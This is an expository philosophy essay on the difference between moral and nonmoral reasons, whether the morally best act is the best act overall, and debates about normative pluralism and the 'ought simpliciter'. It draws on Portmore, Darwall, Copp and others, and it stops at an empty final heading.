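# Moral and nonmoral reasons, and whether maximising a single value yields the best action overall

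## Reasons, requirements and what one ought to do overall

Ethics and the theory of practical reason both study what people have reason to do. Some reasons are moral, such as a stranger's need for help. Others appear to be nonmoral, such as the pleasure of a holiday or a project that someone cares about. The two kinds often favour different acts. Philosophers disagree about how they combine, whether the moral ones always prevail, and whether someone who pursued moral value alone would be doing what they have most reason to do.

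In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Douglas Portmore describes an employee who receives a substantial pay rise and has to decide what to do with the extra money. The employee seems to have most moral reason to give it to effective charities and most self-interested reason to spend it on luxuries. These two claims don't determine what the employee ought to do overall.

### Reasons and their weight

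A normative reason, called simply a "reason" from here on, is a fact that counts for or against doing something. The fact that the money would relieve a stranger's suffering is a reason to give it away, and the fact that the employee would enjoy a better holiday is a reason to keep it. Some philosophers, such as T. M. Scanlon, think we can't explain what a reason is beyond saying that it "counts in favour of" something. Portmore thinks we can. In his view, a reason for an act is a fact that makes it the act one ought to do, unless something defeats that fact. For example, if an untreated cavity will probably lead to a root canal, one ought to have it filled now, unless something else, such as a deadline at work, matters more.

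Everyday English also uses "reason" for what moved a person to act, and for whatever explains the behaviour. If someone snaps at a companion, lack of sleep may explain the outburst and the companion's foot-tapping may have provoked it, but neither fact counts in favour of snapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws the same distinctions with Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motive and his belief in it explains the killing, but no reason favours killing her. Sometimes the same fact both motivates an action and favours it. A finance minister may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, and that fact also favours the tax. A corrupt minister might instead introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

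Reasons differ in weight, which is how much they matter to what a person may, must or ought to do. In one of Portmore's examples, a lecturer would lose over an hour of work by commuting to the office. The lecturer ought to stay at home if only one student wants a meeting but ought to go in if five do, even though no single student's wish would be enough.

The weights of reasons do not always simply add up. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go for a run, but rain makes heat easier to bear, so together they can count less against running than the sum of their separate weights. *Weighing Reasons*, Chris Tucker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records a common reply that heat and rain matter only because of the misery they cause, so one should count the misery instead.

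A reason that is outweighed is still a reason. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought to keep quiet, but the joke's being funny still counts in favour of telling it. A promise made under coercion, by contrast, may give the promiser no reason at all to keep it, so there would be nothing to outweigh. The pay rise case seems closer to the joke, since someone who concludes that the employee ought to donate the money can still accept that the holiday was worth having.

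### Oughts relative to a standard, and the overall ought

"Ought" is often relative to an unstated standard, and Portmore borrows a chess example to show how many standards there can be. A player is in check, and the rules of chess require him to make his only legal move, which is to move his king one square to the left. According to etiquette, he ought to resign, since the position is lost. In terms of self-interest, he ought to offer a draw before his opponent notices how bad his position is. Morally, he ought to take out his phone, because he promised to text his wife during the game, although the rules forbid it.

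However, anyone can invent a standard, such as a "many-books" standard that requires an act to involve touching three or more distinct books. Jogging round the neighbourhood violates it, but nobody has any reason to care. Even a familiar standard can fail to determine what one ought to do overall. Table manners favour waiting until everyone has food, but a diabetic with dangerously low blood sugar plainly ought to eat.

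What one ought to do overall is what one ought to do when every reason, moral and nonmoral, is taken into account. Normative pluralists doubt that any such overall "ought" exists. As a working definition, a moral reason is one that counts for or against an act's being what one morally ought to do, though philosophers dispute what gives a reason that role. Any other reason is nonmoral. Prudential reasons, which concern the agent's own interests, are the usual example.

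Two versions of a story about a promise illustrate the overall ought. A lecturer has promised to meet a student on Friday afternoon to help with a term paper. In the first version, the lecturer is tired and would rather take a nap. The nap is the prudent choice, but overall the lecturer ought to keep the promise. In the second, the lecturer has just cracked a tooth. The pain is excruciating, an emergency clinic at the weekend would cost thousands of dollars extra, and there is no way to warn the student. Here, Portmore argues, the lecturer ought overall to go to the dentist. The promise is a moral reason in both versions, but the reasons against keeping it are stronger in the second. Portmore's verdicts are intuitive, and they assume that a promise and a toothache can be weighed on common terms.

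### Required, permissible and best

An act is permissible by a standard if that standard does not rule it out, and required if no alternative is permissible. An act is therefore morally required if it would be morally wrong not to do it, and required overall if the balance of all reasons leaves no acceptable alternative.

What one ought to do can go beyond what one must do. In Portmore's example, he must send his mother at least a card on Mother's Day, but he ought to send her flowers. She has every right to demand a card, given all that she has done for him. Nobody has the right to demand flowers, but he has most reason to send them because they would mean a good deal to her and be little trouble for him. Portmore explains the difference between "must" and "ought" in terms of blame. He would be blameworthy if he sent nothing and had no excuse, but nobody could blame him for sending only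 the card, even though he ought to do more.

Suppose he can send nothing, send a card alone, or send a card with flowers. Sending nothing is impermissible. The other two options are permissible, but sending flowers with the card is better. He must send a card, because both permissible options include one. Some philosophers use "ought" to mean "must", and on their usage it would be false that he ought to send flowers. Here, what he ought to do is the best option, even if it is not required.

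The same distinctions apply to the pay rise. Giving the money away might be the morally best thing to do without being morally required, and it might not be the best thing to do overall.

"Best act overall" here means the act with most reason in its favour, which need not be the act with the best consequences. In *Opting for the Best*, Portmore (2019) defends the view that one ought to take the option that is best in terms of whatever ultimately matters, but he leaves open what that is. If maximising happiness is what matters, the best option is the one that produces the most happiness, but if following the Golden Rule is what matters, the best option may be different. Respect for rights could also matter, and it seems to in a case from Tucker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Killing one innocent person to save two strangers would presumably be wrong, because the victim's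 right to life outweighs the good of saving one more life. If the killing would save a billion lives, the good consequences would presumably outweigh that right. Consequences supply reasons in both cases, but in the first they do not determine which act has most reason in its favour.

Whether an act is "best" also depends on how one describes the alternatives. Suppose that quitting and eating less would be best for a smoker's health, but that the smoker would eat more after quitting and end up worse off than before. Portmore argues that one should assess fully specified options in their own right: quitting and eating less, quitting and eating more, and carrying on as before. The best of these is quitting and eating less, which involves quitting, so the smoker ought to quit. Others would give more weight to what the smoker would actually do.

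### Maximising a value function

A value function *V* assigns a number to each available act, with higher numbers for acts that are better by the standard in question. An act *a* maximises *V* when *V*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*b*) for every available act *b*. If several acts tie for the highest number, each of them maximises *V*.

Some invented numbers for the pay rise show how the choice of function matters.

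| What the employee does with the rise | Moral value | Overall value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gives all of it to charity | 10 | 7 |
| Gives half and keeps half | 6 | 9 |
| Keeps all of it | 0 | 4 |

An employee who maximises moral value gives everything away, while one who maximises overall value gives half. The two might agree if the numbers in the right-hand column were different. Including that column at all requires the substantial assumption that moral and nonmoral reasons together yield a single score for each act.

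A ranking also doesn't settle which acts are permissible. The table is compatible with a morality that permits keeping the whole rise, and with one that requires giving it all away. Deriving requirements from the numbers takes a further rule, such as that only the top-scoring act is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action points out that the simplest account of weighing, on which one ought to follow the weightiest reasons, has maximisation built into it, and that this fits badly with the common thought that it is often all right to do less than the best. In the Mother's Day case, likewise, a maximiser would send the flowers, while someone who did only what was required could stop at the card.

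Reasons can still conflict when only one value is to be maximised. On a crude form of utilitarianism, the right act is whichever produces the most pleasure in total. Suppose Jenny can bring one guest to a party, and Jack would enjoy it more than Joe. On this theory she ought to take Jack, but the pleasure Joe would get is still a reason to take Joe, so the two reasons compete even though both are based on pleasure.

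### Three separate questions

People who ask whether morality "comes first" may mean any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Moral rationalism is the view that whenever it would be morally wrong not to do something, one must do it, all reasons considered. The view covers only moral requirements. If giving away the pay rise would be admirable but not morally required, moral rationalism does not settle whether the employee ought to give it away.

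Portmore also asks whether the morally best act, or the morally best life, is the best overall. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, and some recommend earning a great deal in order to give most of it away. Portmore imagines a young Wall Street banker who follows this advice strictly. The banker lives in New York on $35,000 a year, shares a cramped apartment, cannot afford to raise a family, and uses time off work to recover from giving a kidney to a stranger. Portmore grants for the sake of argument that this is the morally best life, but still thinks he has good reason to raise a family, travel, take music lessons and teach. He acknowledges that at this point he has only assumed that these reasons are nonmoral and that the moral reasons do not defeat them.

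Portmore accepts moral rationalism but denies that people must always do what they have most moral reason to do. These positions are consistent because morality may require less than the morally best act. If having more moral reason for one act always made every morally inferior alternative impermissible overall, moral rationalism would follow. But rejecting that claim does not refute moral rationalism, which Portmore defends by appealing instead to the connection between wrongdoing and blame.

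A final question, about how agents decide, is whether someone who aims only at moral value would perform the morally best act, or the best act overall. Tucker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a theory of how morality weighs reasons from a theory of how a person should weigh them when deliberating. The example of the corrupt finance minister shows that someone can do what moral reasons favour without any moral aim.

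The reverse can happen too. In Judith Thomson's example, someone comes home and flips a light switch, which through an extraordinary coincidence badly burns a neighbour. A person who cared only about moral value would also have flipped the switch, having no way to foresee the harm. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that one ought not to flip it, and some conclude that what a person ought to do depends only on facts available to that person. This proposal would excuse ignorance, but it would not help an agent who aims only at moral value and so gives no weight to the strong nonmoral reasons they know favour an act.

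## What makes a reason moral or nonmoral

The working definition says that a moral reason counts for or against an act's being what one morally ought to do, but it does not settle which reasons are moral. Many philosophers rely on examples instead, as de Kenessey does in *The Relation between Moral Reasons and Moral Requirement*. In these examples, reasons to keep promises, respect rights and prevent harm are moral, while reasons of self-interest, personal projects and, "perhaps", friendship are nonmoral. Examples cannot resolve the doubt about friendship, which affects much of what people do for those close to them.

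Some philosophers try to draw the line by what a reason is about, others by where it comes from, and others by what it does. Four cases help to test their proposals:

- Kant thought that people ought to cultivate their own talents.
- A parent has a reason to help their own child.
- A teacher passes a student in the corridor, and a smile would slightly cheer the student.
- Someone enjoys Coke more than Pepsi, and so has a reason to choose Coke.

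### Reasons that concern other people

The simplest proposal is that moral reasons concern other people. Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, describes someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The likelihood of rain is a reason to take it, and the nuisance of carrying it is a reason not to. But if the only umbrella belongs to someone else, taking it might be theft and make the owner sad. These further reasons seem moral and the earlier ones prudential, and the obvious difference is that the further ones concern the owner.

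Duties to oneself are the main difficulty for this proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* gives a list of these duties that includes cultivating one's talents and pursuing "one's own perfection". Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, mentions servility, which also seems to be a failing towards oneself. *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended* points out that if moral reasons concern other people by definition, Kant's duties to the self look like a trivial conceptual confusion. It seems likelier that the definition is too narrow. Kanygina, in a thesis on duties to oneself, argues that nobody could establish such a definition before doing some substantive moral philosophy.

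Another argument against duties to oneself does not depend on a definition. If Ann owes Ben ten pounds, Ben can release her from the debt. If Ann owed something to herself, she could presumably release herself whenever she liked, and such a duty hardly seems to bind her. Muñoz replies that the power to release oneself from a duty is coherent. Kanygina denies that this power follows from the power to release others, and argues that people may release themselves only in ways consistent with the value of autonomy. If either reply works, some moral reasons may concern only the agent.

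Philosophers who accept duties to oneself disagree about whether one's own happiness gives rise to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, Kant once said that these duties have nothing to do with well-being, while utilitarians accept at most duties of self-care.

Helping one's own child concerns someone else, so the parent's reason is moral under this proposal. Many people would agree. Hooker (2022), in *Should Philosophical Reflection on Ethics Do Without Moral Concepts?*, lists special obligations of loyalty, gratitude and reparation among the moral convictions that most people hold with great confidence. But de Kenessey allows that reasons of friendship might be nonmoral. If they are, a reason can concern another person without being moral.

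### Reasons with a special source

A different approach looks at what gives moral reasons their force. One old idea, associated with Kant, is that they apply to people whatever they want. Darwall thinks too many other reasons do the same for this to set moral reasons apart. If knowledge is worth pursuing for its own sake, even people with no interest in it have a reason to promote it, yet it does not seem wrong to leave that to others. Prudential reasons can also hold regardless of present desires. In Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments, some children did not want to wait for a larger treat, but they may still have had a prudential reason to wait.

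Smith, in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, adds a requirement of impartiality, which Dale Dorsey also takes to be a mark of morality. In Smith's view, a moral reason must not depend on the agent's desires and must rest on features of agents as such, not just on features of one particular agent. Suppose Smith is hurrying to catch a train to a play he has always wanted to see, and passes someone struggling with parcels. The person's need for help is a moral reason to stop. Smith's chance to see the play is a nonmoral reason to hurry on, since it depends on what he wants.

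It is less clear how Smith's test applies to the parent. The parent's reason might count as impartial because any parent has a reason to help their own child. But any person also has a reason to look after their own health, so if this generality is enough, prudential reasons may be moral too. If it is not enough, a parent's special reason is nonmoral, and only the reason that any bystander would have to help the child is moral. This would be a surprising conclusion about the obligations of loyalty on Hooker's list.

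Impartiality can also mean equal concern for everyone who can be benefited or harmed. Moral reasons would then be facts about the good of all these beings, counted equally. Darwall accepts that one can define moral reasons in this way, but asks what the definition would achieve, since nothing about what anyone should do, or how anyone should react, would depend on whether a reason counted as moral. An act might also be good from the point of view of universal concern although nobody has any reason to do it, as can happen with acts that are good from the point of view of etiquette. Darwall thinks that equal respect, the Kantian alternative to equal concern, does not help to define moral reasons independently of duty, because respecting people already means accepting duties towards them.

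Another suggestion is that moral reasons are those that move a morally good person. This is circular if a good person is defined as someone moved by moral reasons. Defining a good person as someone who deserves moral esteem avoids the circle, but Darwall objects that esteem tells us too little about reasons for action. We could think less of Gauguin for leaving his family to paint in Tahiti, without thinking that he did anything culpably wrong, and still accept that his artistic prospects gave him sufficient reason to go.

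Sachs (2015), in *Direct Moral Grounding and the Legal Model of Moral Normativity*, proposes that moral reasons come from moral requirements. Most moral philosophers think that ordinary facts, such as someone's pain, give us moral reasons, and that these reasons explain what morality requires. On Sachs's view, ordinary facts explain the requirements, and the requirements explain the reasons. This would give moral reasons a distinctive origin. But the smile is a difficult case for this view unless the teacher's reason could come from some requirement.

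In *Are There Distinctively Moral Reasons?*, Forcehimes and Semrau (2018) doubt that any attempt to say what makes a reason moral will succeed. They call it a "dogma" that some reasons are distinctively moral, examine four ways of defending it, and reject them all. Their discussion covers the asymmetry between oneself and others, and the role of social practices. Portmore relies on their paper when he denies that moral reasons have a distinctive content or ground. But he keeps the distinction between moral and nonmoral reasons because he thinks moral reasons have a distinctive function.

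### Reasons with a moral function

Darwall's own account is also functional. He proposes that moral reasons are facts that tend to make an act obligatory or prohibited, where an obligatory act is one that a person would be blameworthy for omitting without an excuse. On this account, to call a reason moral is to say that it bears on what people are accountable for, which gives the category a purpose that he found missing from rival accounts.

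A fact can tend to make an act obligatory, and so be a moral reason, even when the act is not obligatory. Suppose someone is not obliged to do a little more good for strangers because it would require a very great personal sacrifice. The strangers' good is still a moral reason, because it would have made the act obligatory if the sacrifice had been smaller. Darwall contrasts this with a promise from which the other person has released the promiser. The fact that the promise was made no longer tends to make it wrong not to do what was promised, so it is no longer a moral reason.

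Portmore thinks Darwall's definition excludes too much. The fact that a smile would slightly cheer the student seems to be a moral reason for the teacher to smile, and if nothing counts against smiling, the teacher morally ought to smile. But a teacher who walks past without smiling has not violated an obligation. Portmore concludes that moral reasons tend to make an act what one *morally ought* to do, even if no one could demand it.

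Darwall could answer that there is a general duty to do good, so the student's pleasure does tend to make smiling obligatory. He assumes such a duty in the case of the large sacrifice, where the sacrifice explains why the tendency does not result in an obligation. But smiling in the corridor requires almost no sacrifice from the teacher, and it is hard to find anything else that would explain why smiling is not obligatory. Darwall would have to find an explanation, accept that not smiling is wrong, or deny that the reason to smile is moral.

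Portmore defines moral reasons in terms of what one morally ought to do, so his definition is only as clear as that idea. He explains the idea through guilt, which he takes to be what distinguishes moral blame from other kinds. If people fail without excuse to do what they are morally obliged to do, it is fitting for them to feel guilty. If they fail to do what they merely morally ought to do, guilt would be fitting if there were someone who could rightly have demanded the act. This gives "morally ought" some content, but it also brings Portmore's account closer to Darwall's, since both now depend on blame.

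The accounts sort the four test cases differently:

| The reason | Concerns other people | Impartial and independent of desire (Smith) | Tends to make the act obligatory (Darwall) | Tends to make the act what one morally ought to do (Portmore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To cultivate one's own talents | Nonmoral | Unclear | Moral, if Kant is right about the duty | Moral, if Kant is right about the duty |
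| To help one's own child | Moral | Unclear | Moral | Moral |
| To smile at the student | Moral | Moral | Nonmoral, if Portmore is right | Moral |
| To choose the tastier drink | Nonmoral | Nonmoral | Depends on the moral theory | Depends on the moral theory |

### Nonmoral reasons that matter morally

Shelly Kagan and Portmore disagree about whether nonmoral reasons can affect whether an act is wrong. Kagan has argued that the reasons relevant to what morality requires must themselves be moral, which is a natural view if moral reasons are the ones that favour an act morally. Portmore uses a case called the Trivial Promise to explain why he disagrees.

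Portmore has promised to meet a student to discuss an exam grade from last semester. He then learns that he can have a free trip round the world on a luxury sailing yacht. He has always dreamed of such a trip, which would normally cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. To get the place he must drive to the city at once, which means missing the appointment, and he cannot warn the student. He goes. When he gets back, he apologises profusely, more than compensates the student for the inconvenience, and reschedules the meeting for as soon as suits the student.

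Portmore thinks it was not wrong to miss the appointment, although it would have been without the offer of the trip. But he does not think the trip made driving to the city morally better in any respect. If anything, there was a moral reason to stay, because he stipulates that his place on the trip would otherwise have gone to someone who deserved it more. The trip is what Portmore calls a morally relevant nonmoral reason, because it helps to determine whether going is permissible but does not count morally in favour of going.

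Facts can be morally relevant without favouring or disfavouring anything. Suppose Portmore passes a man struggling to change a flat tyre on an empty road. The reason to stop is stronger because nobody else is around. It may be weaker if the man ignored a warning last month that he needed new tyres. Neither fact is itself a reason to stop or to drive on, but each could affect what Portmore morally ought to do.

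In *Perform a Justified Option*, Joshua Gert (2014) doubts this category, and thinks that the phrase "morally relevant non-moral reason" should "raise some eyebrows". If the trip can morally justify missing the appointment, he asks, why not accept that it counts morally in favour of missing it? He points out that the trip seems to be a moral reason by the definitions of two philosophers whom Portmore cites with approval. Michael Slote counts as a moral reason any consideration with argumentative force towards a moral conclusion, and Michael Bratman counts any reason that helps to determine the moral balance.

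Portmore replies that justifying an act is different from favouring it. He imagines a morality in which people ought to produce as much pleasure as they can for others without violating anyone's rights, and in which everyone has a right not to be slapped by other people but not a right against being slapped by themselves. The fact that a face is my own then helps make it permissible for me to slap it, but plainly does not count in favour of slapping it.

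This shows that a fact can justify an act without favouring it. But the fact that the face is mine is no reason at all to slap it, whereas the trip is a reason to drive to the city. Gert could accept Portmore's point about the face and still hold that when a genuine reason morally justifies an act, it also morally favours it.

A better reply is to ask what we would think if Portmore had kept the appointment. If the trip gave him a moral reason to go that outweighed the promise, keeping the promise would have been the morally worse choice. Yet it seems noble, if perhaps foolish, to give up a lifelong dream for the sake of a student's appointment and a more deserving traveller. Gert might answer that the moral reason to go is too weak to outweigh the promise. But then something else has to explain why going was permissible. Portmore's explanation is that a reason can have more weight in justifying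 an act than in requiring it.

### Whether every reason is moral, or none is

Some philosophers think there are no nonmoral reasons. Haldane (2011), in *Is Every Action Morally Significant?*, argues that every human action is morally significant. In his view, reasons for action ultimately concern promoting or protecting the human good. Some are stronger or more urgent because they affect that good more extensively or more immediately, not because they belong to a separate moral category. Enjoying a drink is presumably a small part of the human good, so the choice between Coke and Pepsi would be a very minor moral matter. Haldane adds that morality can apply to every action without always being demanding.

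In the blog post *Are there non-moral reasons?*, Chappell (2008) argues that any genuine reason counts morally. If nonmoral reasons could outweigh moral ones, people could have most reason to do something wrong. But someone who does what they have most reason to do has made no practical mistake, so their act is justified, and Chappell thinks it a platitude that wrong acts are unjustified. A sufficiently good reason for an act therefore shows that the act is permissible. From this he infers that any genuine reason is relevant to what one morally ought to do.

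Ordinary language seems to count against Chappell's view, since we call reasons of self-interest prudential, not moral. He replies that "prudential" is just the more informative word, as "cat" is a more informative description of Fluffy than "animal". On his view, prudential reasons are also moral, because everyone has a moral reason to make people better off, and the agent is one of those people.

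One reader of the post objected that Chappell had assumed what he needed to prove, that acting on sufficient reason always clears a person of wrongdoing. Chappell answered that it would be unreasonable to blame someone for doing what, all things considered, they ought to do. Another reader imagined having to choose between his own life and someone else's finger, and argued that giving up his life to save the finger would be stupid but not immoral. Chappell replied that it is ad hoc to require people to put lives before fingers except when the life is their own, and that any utilitarian would call the sacrifice wrong.

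Another example in the discussion resembles the Trivial Promise. Albert has promised to visit Betty on Sunday, but then finds that he will lose money unless he stays away. If morality permits him to stay away, his finances have affected what is permissible, but it does not follow that he morally ought to protect them. Chappell granted that they might not be a moral reason in the ordinary sense, and was happy to call them a "potentially morally relevant reason" instead.

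That concession makes his view much weaker. It allows that every reason might affect whether an act is wrong, which Portmore could accept, but it does not imply that every reason makes an act morally better. Darwall also thinks that nobody can have sufficient reason to act wrongly, but he denies that the personal burdens that defeat an obligation are moral reasons. So the connection between wrongness and justification is not enough to show that all reasons are moral.

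Portmore uses soft drinks to test the claim that all reasons are moral. If he gets more pleasure from Coke than from Pepsi, he has a reason to choose Coke, but the choice does not seem morally better in any way. He uses a similar example against the opposite claim, that no reasons are moral. If Pepsi treats its workers better than Coca-Cola does, this seems to be a moral reason to buy Pepsi's stock. Both verdicts rest on intuition, and Haldane could answer that we overlook the moral side of trivial choices because they are trivial.

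Few philosophers defend the view that no reasons are moral, but Roger Crisp comes close to it in *Reasons and the Good* (2006), the book that Hooker's paper discusses. Crisp argues that philosophers should do without moral concepts when they look for ultimate reasons. If A killed B against B's will, B would lose well-being and autonomy. These losses already give A reasons not to kill B, so Crisp asks what further reason A gets from morality forbidding it. He compares the morality that people actually accept to the law, since both help to control behaviour. Morality does this more effectively because people believe that wrongness itself gives them reasons. He thinks we can explain this belief without supposing it is true.

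Hooker replies that a belief's usefulness is not evidence for or against its truth. He also thinks that principles about wrongness can help when reasons conflict. If B is threatening A's life, there are reasons both for and against killing B, and a principle permitting self-defence helps to settle which prevail. Even if Crisp is right, there may still be moral reasons in Portmore's sense. Crisp accepts that everyone has a reason to promote well-being impartially, and many people would regard this as an obvious moral reason. It would also be one by Portmore's definition, provided that it tends to make acts what one morally ought to do.

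### How the boundary depends on the moral theory

Portmore admits in a footnote that classical utilitarians would disagree with him about the yacht, because they count the agent's own pleasure in the total that people ought to maximise. On their view, the pleasure of sailing round the world is a moral reason to go, and the pleasure of drinking Coke is a moral reason to drink it. Portmore says only that these reasons seem nonmoral, not that every moral theory would agree.

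Suppose that choosing Coke would give the drinker three more units of pleasure, while choosing Pepsi would give Pepsi's workers two more. According to classical utilitarianism, the drinker morally ought to choose Coke, because that produces more pleasure overall. But if morality counts only other people's pleasure, the drinker morally ought to choose Pepsi. Portmore's definition is compatible with both results, because it specifies the role a reason must play to be moral, and we need a moral theory to determine which facts play that role.

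Where the line between moral and nonmoral reasons falls affects whether the morally best act could differ from the best act overall. If every reason is moral, and each has the same weight morally as it has overall, the two acts must be the same. In the pay rise case, the employee's enjoyment of a holiday would then be part of the moral value of keeping some of the money. De Kenessey denies that the weights are always equal. He thinks one's own enjoyment can matter more to what one ought to do than it matters morally. Even with equal weights, calling every reason moral would not settle how much the employee should give away, since the employee would still have to weigh the holiday against the strangers' needs.

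## Whether moral and nonmoral reasons can be weighed together

An employee who weighs a holiday against the needs of strangers assumes that the two can be compared on one scale, as does anyone who calls an act the best overall. Normative pluralists reject this assumption. They hold that there is something the employee morally ought to do and something the employee ought to do out of self-interest, and that if the two differ, there is no further fact about what the employee ought to do overall. Philosophers on both sides of this debate usually call the overall ought the "ought simpliciter".

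### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

The worry goes back to Henry Sidgwick, whose *The Methods of Ethics* first appeared in 1874. Sidgwick compared utilitarianism, on which people ought to seek the greatest happiness for everyone, with egoism, on which they ought to seek their own. He thought it reasonable to accept both, because each person is a separate individual with a special concern for their own life and also part of a larger whole. In the rare cases where duty and self-interest clearly conflict, he could find nothing to settle which should prevail. In the first edition he feared that the "cosmos of duty" would be "reduced to a chaos". He later dropped this line, but Hambly (2024) points out in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason* that the seventh edition still mentions a "fundamental contradiction" that he did not know how to resolve.

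Derek Parfit took Sidgwick to argue that we could compare the two kinds of reason only from a third, neutral point of view, and that no such point of view exists. Parfit replied that we can compare them from our actual point of view. Hambly broadly agrees. Suppose you must give a benefit to either A or B. If you are A, you have a reason to choose A that you would not have if both were strangers. Imagining the choice from different points of view helps you notice such reasons but does not create them. You can then ask which is stronger.

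In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang adds that Sidgwick's scepticism rested on his admitted inability to see how the two kinds of value could be combined. This is not an argument that nobody could combine them, though David Copp has tried to supply one.

### Copp's argument

Copp's *The Ring of Gyges*, published in 1997, takes its title from a story in Plato's *Republic*. Gyges, a shepherd, finds a ring that makes him invisible. He can use it to murder the king of Lydia and take the throne, and he would live much better as king. By the standard of self-interest he ought to kill the king, and by the standard of morality he ought not to. Baker, in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, explains Copp's argument that nothing could settle what Gyges ought overall to do. Its steps are roughly these:

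1. Morality and self-interest can support opposite verdicts about the same act.
2. Only a standard that is normatively more important than all others could settle the conflict. Call this standard S.
3. A standard can be more important than others only as judged by some standard. So if S is supreme, there must be an authoritative standard, R, by which it is supreme.
4. Either R is S itself, or R is a different standard.
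5. If R is S, the argument for S is circular. Morality also comes first by the standard of morality, and self-interest by the standard of self-interest.
6. If R is a different standard, its ranking of S settles the matter only if R is the most important standard. But then S is not the most important, which contradicts the assumption that it is.
7. So no standard is supreme, and there is no fact about what Gyges ought overall to do.

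Owen McLeod questions the contradiction in step 6, since S might be supreme in ranking acts while R is supreme in ranking standards. But Brown (2023) explains in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter* that Copp can then ask what gives R its authority. If the answer is another standard, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end. Dale Dorsey calls this regress "problematic in the extreme", while David Killoren thinks it may be harmless. Even if Killoren is right, an infinite series of standards is a lot to accept to say that Gyges ought not to commit murder.

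### Other forms of pluralism

Evan Tiffany defends a similar view in *Deflationary Normative Pluralism* (2007), but does not argue, as Copp does, that an overall ought is incoherent. He observes that people justify their actions by citing considerations such as desires, laws, social norms, beauty and moral value, which do not seem to have a common source. How people combine these considerations is a question for psychology, but Tiffany thinks we can say how they *should* combine them only from a particular standpoint, which others can criticise from their own. On his view, a person can still side with morality, much as a fan supports an ice hockey team, but no philosophical argument can show that this is the right side.

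Brown objects that considerations with different sources can still be reasons of the same kind. People may have duties to their friends because of the friendship, and a duty to help strangers that doesn't depend on any relationship. It would not follow that these duties belong to separate systems that nobody can compare.

Pluralists also disagree about how many standards give people reasons. Tiffany seems willing to include almost any coherent standard, even standards of rudeness and anarchy. Spencer Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, replies that there would be endless reasons on every side of every choice, and nothing could make a difference to what anyone should do. Copp includes only standards that help people deal with general problems, such as how to live together peacefully. But it is hard to say which problems count. Case argues that if Copp appeals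 to what most people want or worry about, he still has to explain why that matters, and if he appeals to what morality requires, he is favouring one of the standards in dispute.

Baker asks what "supreme" could mean, rather than what makes a standard supreme. Gyges already faces too many oughts, so it is unclear how adding an overall ought would help. Philosophers say that the overall ought "trumps" the others, or has more "authority", or concerns what he *really* ought to do. Baker regards these phrases as metaphor and mere emphasis. If they mean that Gyges ought to heed the overall ought, we need to know which sense of "ought" is used in "ought to heed". If they mean that the overall ought is the one that will move him to act, a strong desire could do the same.

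A natural answer is that the overall ought takes account of all reasons, while the moral ought takes account of only some. Baker asks whether "all reasons" includes those of etiquette and other social conventions. If it doesn't, someone must explain why those reasons lack authority, but authority was the idea that needed explaining. If it does, the Mafia's code of silence gives a mafioso a genuine reason to torture an informer, even if he has come to hate the Mafia. Baker concedes that including such reasons would give the overall ought a clear meaning, but he finds the result preposterous.

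Mathea Slåttholm Sagdahl takes a different approach in *Normative Pluralism* (2022), the book Hambly's paper discusses. She thinks the concept of an overall ought is "coherent but empty". Like most opponents of pluralism, she starts from reasons rather than codes or standpoints, and she denies that every code provides reasons. But she holds that moral and prudential reasons are noncomparable, so no moral reason is stronger than, weaker than or as strong as a prudential one.

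Sagdahl supports this with Sidgwick's idea that each of us is both a separate individual and part of a larger whole. But people also belong to families, nations and a species, and she has to explain why these memberships do not create further sets of noncomparable reasons. She tentatively appeals to an argument David Brink draws from Kant. Every rational agent is both a rational agent in general and one particular agent, and Brink suggests that each of these aspects has its own set of requirements. Hambly replies that a requirement to promote one's own rational agency would not amount to prudence. Someone in chronic pain might benefit from ending their life, but doing so would end their agency. Hambly also objects that Brink asserts the second set of requirements without arguing for it.

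### Where the overall ought gets its authority

In *Just Plain "Ought"* (2001), McLeod suggests that the supremacy of the overall ought might be a basic fact that nothing explains. This suggestion challenges Copp's premise that a standard can be supreme only as judged by some standard. Baker thinks the reply succeeds against Copp. Many philosophers already accept that some normative facts are basic, such as the fact that something is a reason, so accepting one more makes their view only slightly harder to defend. If normative facts instead reduce to natural ones, a natural fact could explain the supremacy without itself being a standard. But McLeod's suggestion does not help with Baker's complaint, since calling supremacy basic leaves unclear what it is.

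According to Portmore's review of *The Limits of Moral Authority* (2016), Dorsey denies that morality, prudence and other standpoints have normative authority of their own, and posits an independent standpoint of practical reason. The overall ought therefore has no competing authorities to override. Morality still matters, but only because people have reason to follow it. Brown doubts that we could say what morality is on this account, because it separates morality from its role in decisions. He cites Sarah Stroud's point that a system people had learned they could ignore might not be recognisable as a morality.

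Brown's own reply is that Gyges can consistently believe both that he morally ought to spare the king and that he prudentially ought to kill him, since both can be true. The two beliefs would pull him in opposite directions only if each committed him to acting on it, and Brown denies that they do. Only the judgement that he ought *overall* to do something commits him to doing it. This judgement's role in deliberation is to settle what to do in a way that isn't arbitrary. Brown thinks that this role determines what the judgement is about, namely whatever makes it appropriate to act. On this view, what Gyges morally ought to do is what he would have to do overall if only moral considerations counted.

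This gives Baker a definition that does not depend on metaphor. It also suggests how to deal with etiquette and the Mafia, since someone can recognise that a code prescribes an act without being at all committed to doing it. Brown acknowledges that his account assumes both a close connection between overall judgements and intentions and a disputed theory of how concepts get their content. Even granting these assumptions, a concept can have a role without anything in the world corresponding to it. Sagdahl could accept Brown's account of the concept and still say that when morality and prudence conflict, no fact makes an overall judgement correct.

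### The ordinary use of "ought"

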